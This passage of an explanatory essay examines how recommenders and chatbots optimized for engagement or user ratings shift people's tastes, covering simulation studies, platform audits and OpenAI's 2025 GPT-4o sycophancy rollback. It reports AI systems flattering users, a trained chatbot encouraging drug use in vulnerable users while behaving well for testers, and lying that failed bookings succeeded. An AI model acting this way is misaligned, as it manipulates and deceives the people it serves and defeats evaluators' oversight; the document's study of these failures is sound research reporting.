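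chess every week = 0.4 + 9 × 0.7 = 6.7

A system trained to maximize only the next click would show her cookery, while one trained on all ten weeks would show her chess. YouTube's 2016 model was short-sighted in this sense because it scored each suggestion by the minutes watched on that video. Someone who replied to the forum question pointed out that Facebook had experimented with reinforcement learning, which can take later rewards into account, to decide when to send notifications. They added that it was unclear whether a short-sighted method would have done just as well.

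### What the simulations found

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when short-sighted software starts to behave as if it looked ahead. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if acting on it would improve the software's score but the training method doesn't lead the software to do so.

One of their tests is a game based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which the software plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. Software that always defects therefore averages −0.5 points a round, while software that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers told it to consider only the current round, so it passed the test if it defected.

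Simple learning methods nearly always passed. Many runs failed when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several copies of the software at once and regularly replaces the weakest with duplicates of the strongest. Copies that happened to cooperate made their own next rounds easier, scored higher and survived, although each one was learning only from its current reward. (Q-learning, another common method, failed in three of five runs without any such selection.)

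Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and how often they returned depended on that interest. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers stress that readers changed "by construction", so the simulation shows that a training method can speed up such changes, but not that real readers change this way.

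Companies do something a little like population-based training when they run many A/B tests and keep the versions that raise engagement. This could favour a version that changes its users, even if the model inside it optimizes only for the next click. But a test of a week or two leaves little time for people's tastes to change and produce extra clicks, so selection for such versions is probably weak.

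Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared short-sighted recommenders with far-sighted ones in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle, and users got more from items that pointed the same way. All users' tastes started near 130 degrees. The researchers made users choose less randomly when their tastes were around 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting tastes there.

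They then scored the users' choices by the users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the site had shown them random items.

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By original tastes | By tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

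A company that measured only engagement would see just the left-hand column and choose the ordinary far-sighted recommender. The items that recommender led people to choose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. Training on all three scores kept people much closer to their original tastes but gave up some engagement. The short-sighted recommender also shifted people's tastes, though less, so a company can change its users' tastes even with software that doesn't look ahead.

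Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which a far-sighted system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledged that not all real settings are like this. They also wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

### What has turned up on real platforms

In Senate testimony in July 2023, reproduced in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell said that "theoretical analysis and simulations" suggested that recommenders manipulate users, and he blamed the companies' secrecy for the lack of large experiments. He appealed to common sense for the link between being predictable and being extreme. That link is doubtful. A devoted gardener may be as easy to predict as a political extremist, so software could make people more predictable without making them more extreme.

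Several studies show that recommendations influence people. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* describes laboratory experiments in which the rating a system displayed affected how much people said they liked television programmes they had just watched. Aridor (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, reports a field experiment on the film site MovieLens. Recommendations increased viewing by more than awareness of the films alone would explain, apparently because people also took them as information about films they hadn't seen. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week experiment on Spotify in which nudges led people to explore more music. The effect faded, but some change remained in the listeners' profiles.

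These results show that recommendations can change choices and even reported tastes. They don't show that any recommender learned to make people predictable.

A study of Amazon customers, reposted on HackerNoon as *Ensuring Ethical AI*, comes closer to Russell's claim. It analysed more than 50,000 customers and found that their preferences had become harder to change over time. But the calculation worked only for certain customers, so the result may not apply to the rest, and a trend over time can't show that the software caused the change.

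*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave automated accounts interests and recorded how their feeds changed. In one set of tests, videos that matched an account's interests quickly rose to around 70% of the feed. When accounts had both a polarizing interest and a neutral one, their feeds moved away from the polarizing topic if it was climate change, vaccines or the flat earth, but the mix stayed stable for American politics and cookery.

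Software that pushed users to extremes would presumably have done the opposite, although TikTok may have separate rules against misinformation that hide such a tendency. The accounts also had no tastes that could change, so the audit can show only what happened to the feeds.

A feed can also change for a long time without any change in the user's tastes. Luo and colleagues think this happened in their sleep-reminder experiment because the campaign corrected the software's estimate of users' tastes.

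The X experiment is the best evidence so far that a real ranking changed opinions, but it didn't measure how predictable people became or examine why the algorithm chose what it did. A company could test Russell's claim by giving one random group a short-sighted recommender and another a far-sighted one for a year, then showing both groups the same feed and checking whose clicks were easier to predict. Google has already used a final period of identical treatment for all groups to measure ads blindness.

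### A fault that OpenAI withdrew within days

The delay was much shorter when a chatbot company made a similar mistake. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and this took about a day.

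The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It called this an early assessment and reported no test that removed only the user ratings.

Like Facebook, OpenAI had evidence of a problem before the launch. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, but its launch process had no specific test for it. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and OpenAI released the update because the people who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision.

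In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That can't be the whole explanation, because the flattery was visible in single replies. A test for sycophancy could have caught it before launch without following users for months.

Users could also see the sycophancy in GPT-4o. They could post a fawning reply online, and anyone who had used ChatGPT the week before could tell that it had changed. The change was sudden and reached many people at once. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, wrote that it was "a big story" and that several journalists had already contacted him. Harm from a feed is harder to show this way because other people create the posts it ranks, and users can't see what a different ranking would have given them.

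If OpenAI had introduced the same flattery through 50 small updates, users would have had no obvious change to complain about. Milder sycophancy had attracted much less attention, although researchers had been documenting it in language models since 2022. The rollback restored a more balanced version, but OpenAI had presumably also released that one without a specific sycophancy test.

Other effects might not be visible in any single conversation. People who come to depend on a chatbot, see less of their friends or slowly adopt its opinions may find every reply reasonable. To measure such effects, a company would need to run a holdout for months and keep checking how people use the product. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier.

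### Harm aimed at a few users

A chatbot might also treat most people well and a few badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on ratings from users simulated by language models. In one experiment, the chatbot gave advice in therapy-like conversations. Some users had background descriptions that implied they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they gave it good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

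In another experiment, the chatbot tried to book tickets with software that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

The trained models often scored little worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and sometimes scored better. One likely reason is that a tester who doesn't seem vulnerable gets the same good answers as most users, however many questions they ask. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked better, but sometimes produced subtler manipulation. Reading the model's written reasoning was also of limited help, because training had distorted it to justify whatever earned good ratings.

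The experiment made the vulnerable users easy to identify because their descriptions contained the cues. Real users may give fewer cues, although a chatbot that remembers past conversations could collect them over time. OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated ratings do not represent real feedback in every setting. Their results show that training on ratings can produce targeted harm, but not that any company's chatbot has learned to target users this way.

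### An objective that people chose and kept

One objection to the comparison is that the recommenders did what their owners wanted. The companies chose engagement as the objective, made money from it and kept it after their staff had warned them. On this view, the history is about companies whose interests differed from the public's, and it provides little evidence about machines with faulty goals.

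This describes the later years well, but the beginning less well. YouTube adopted watch time partly to stop rewarding misleading thumbnails, and no public document suggests that its managers expected the new score to favour false cancer cures. People choose the rewards for chatbots too. OpenAI decided to train on thumbs-up ratings and released the update when users in its tests responded well. A company may knowingly keep a reward that it first adopted by mistake, so evidence that managers eventually knew about a fault doesn't show that they foresaw it.

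The comparison is weakest for the last part of Russell's argument, in which a capable system deceives people about its intentions. The record contains no evidence that YouTube's or Facebook's software concealed anything. People kept the evidence from the public, while engineers with access could measure what the ranking did whenever they chose. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained is closer to the system Russell describes, since it lied about bookings and behaved well with the users least likely to reward it for harm.
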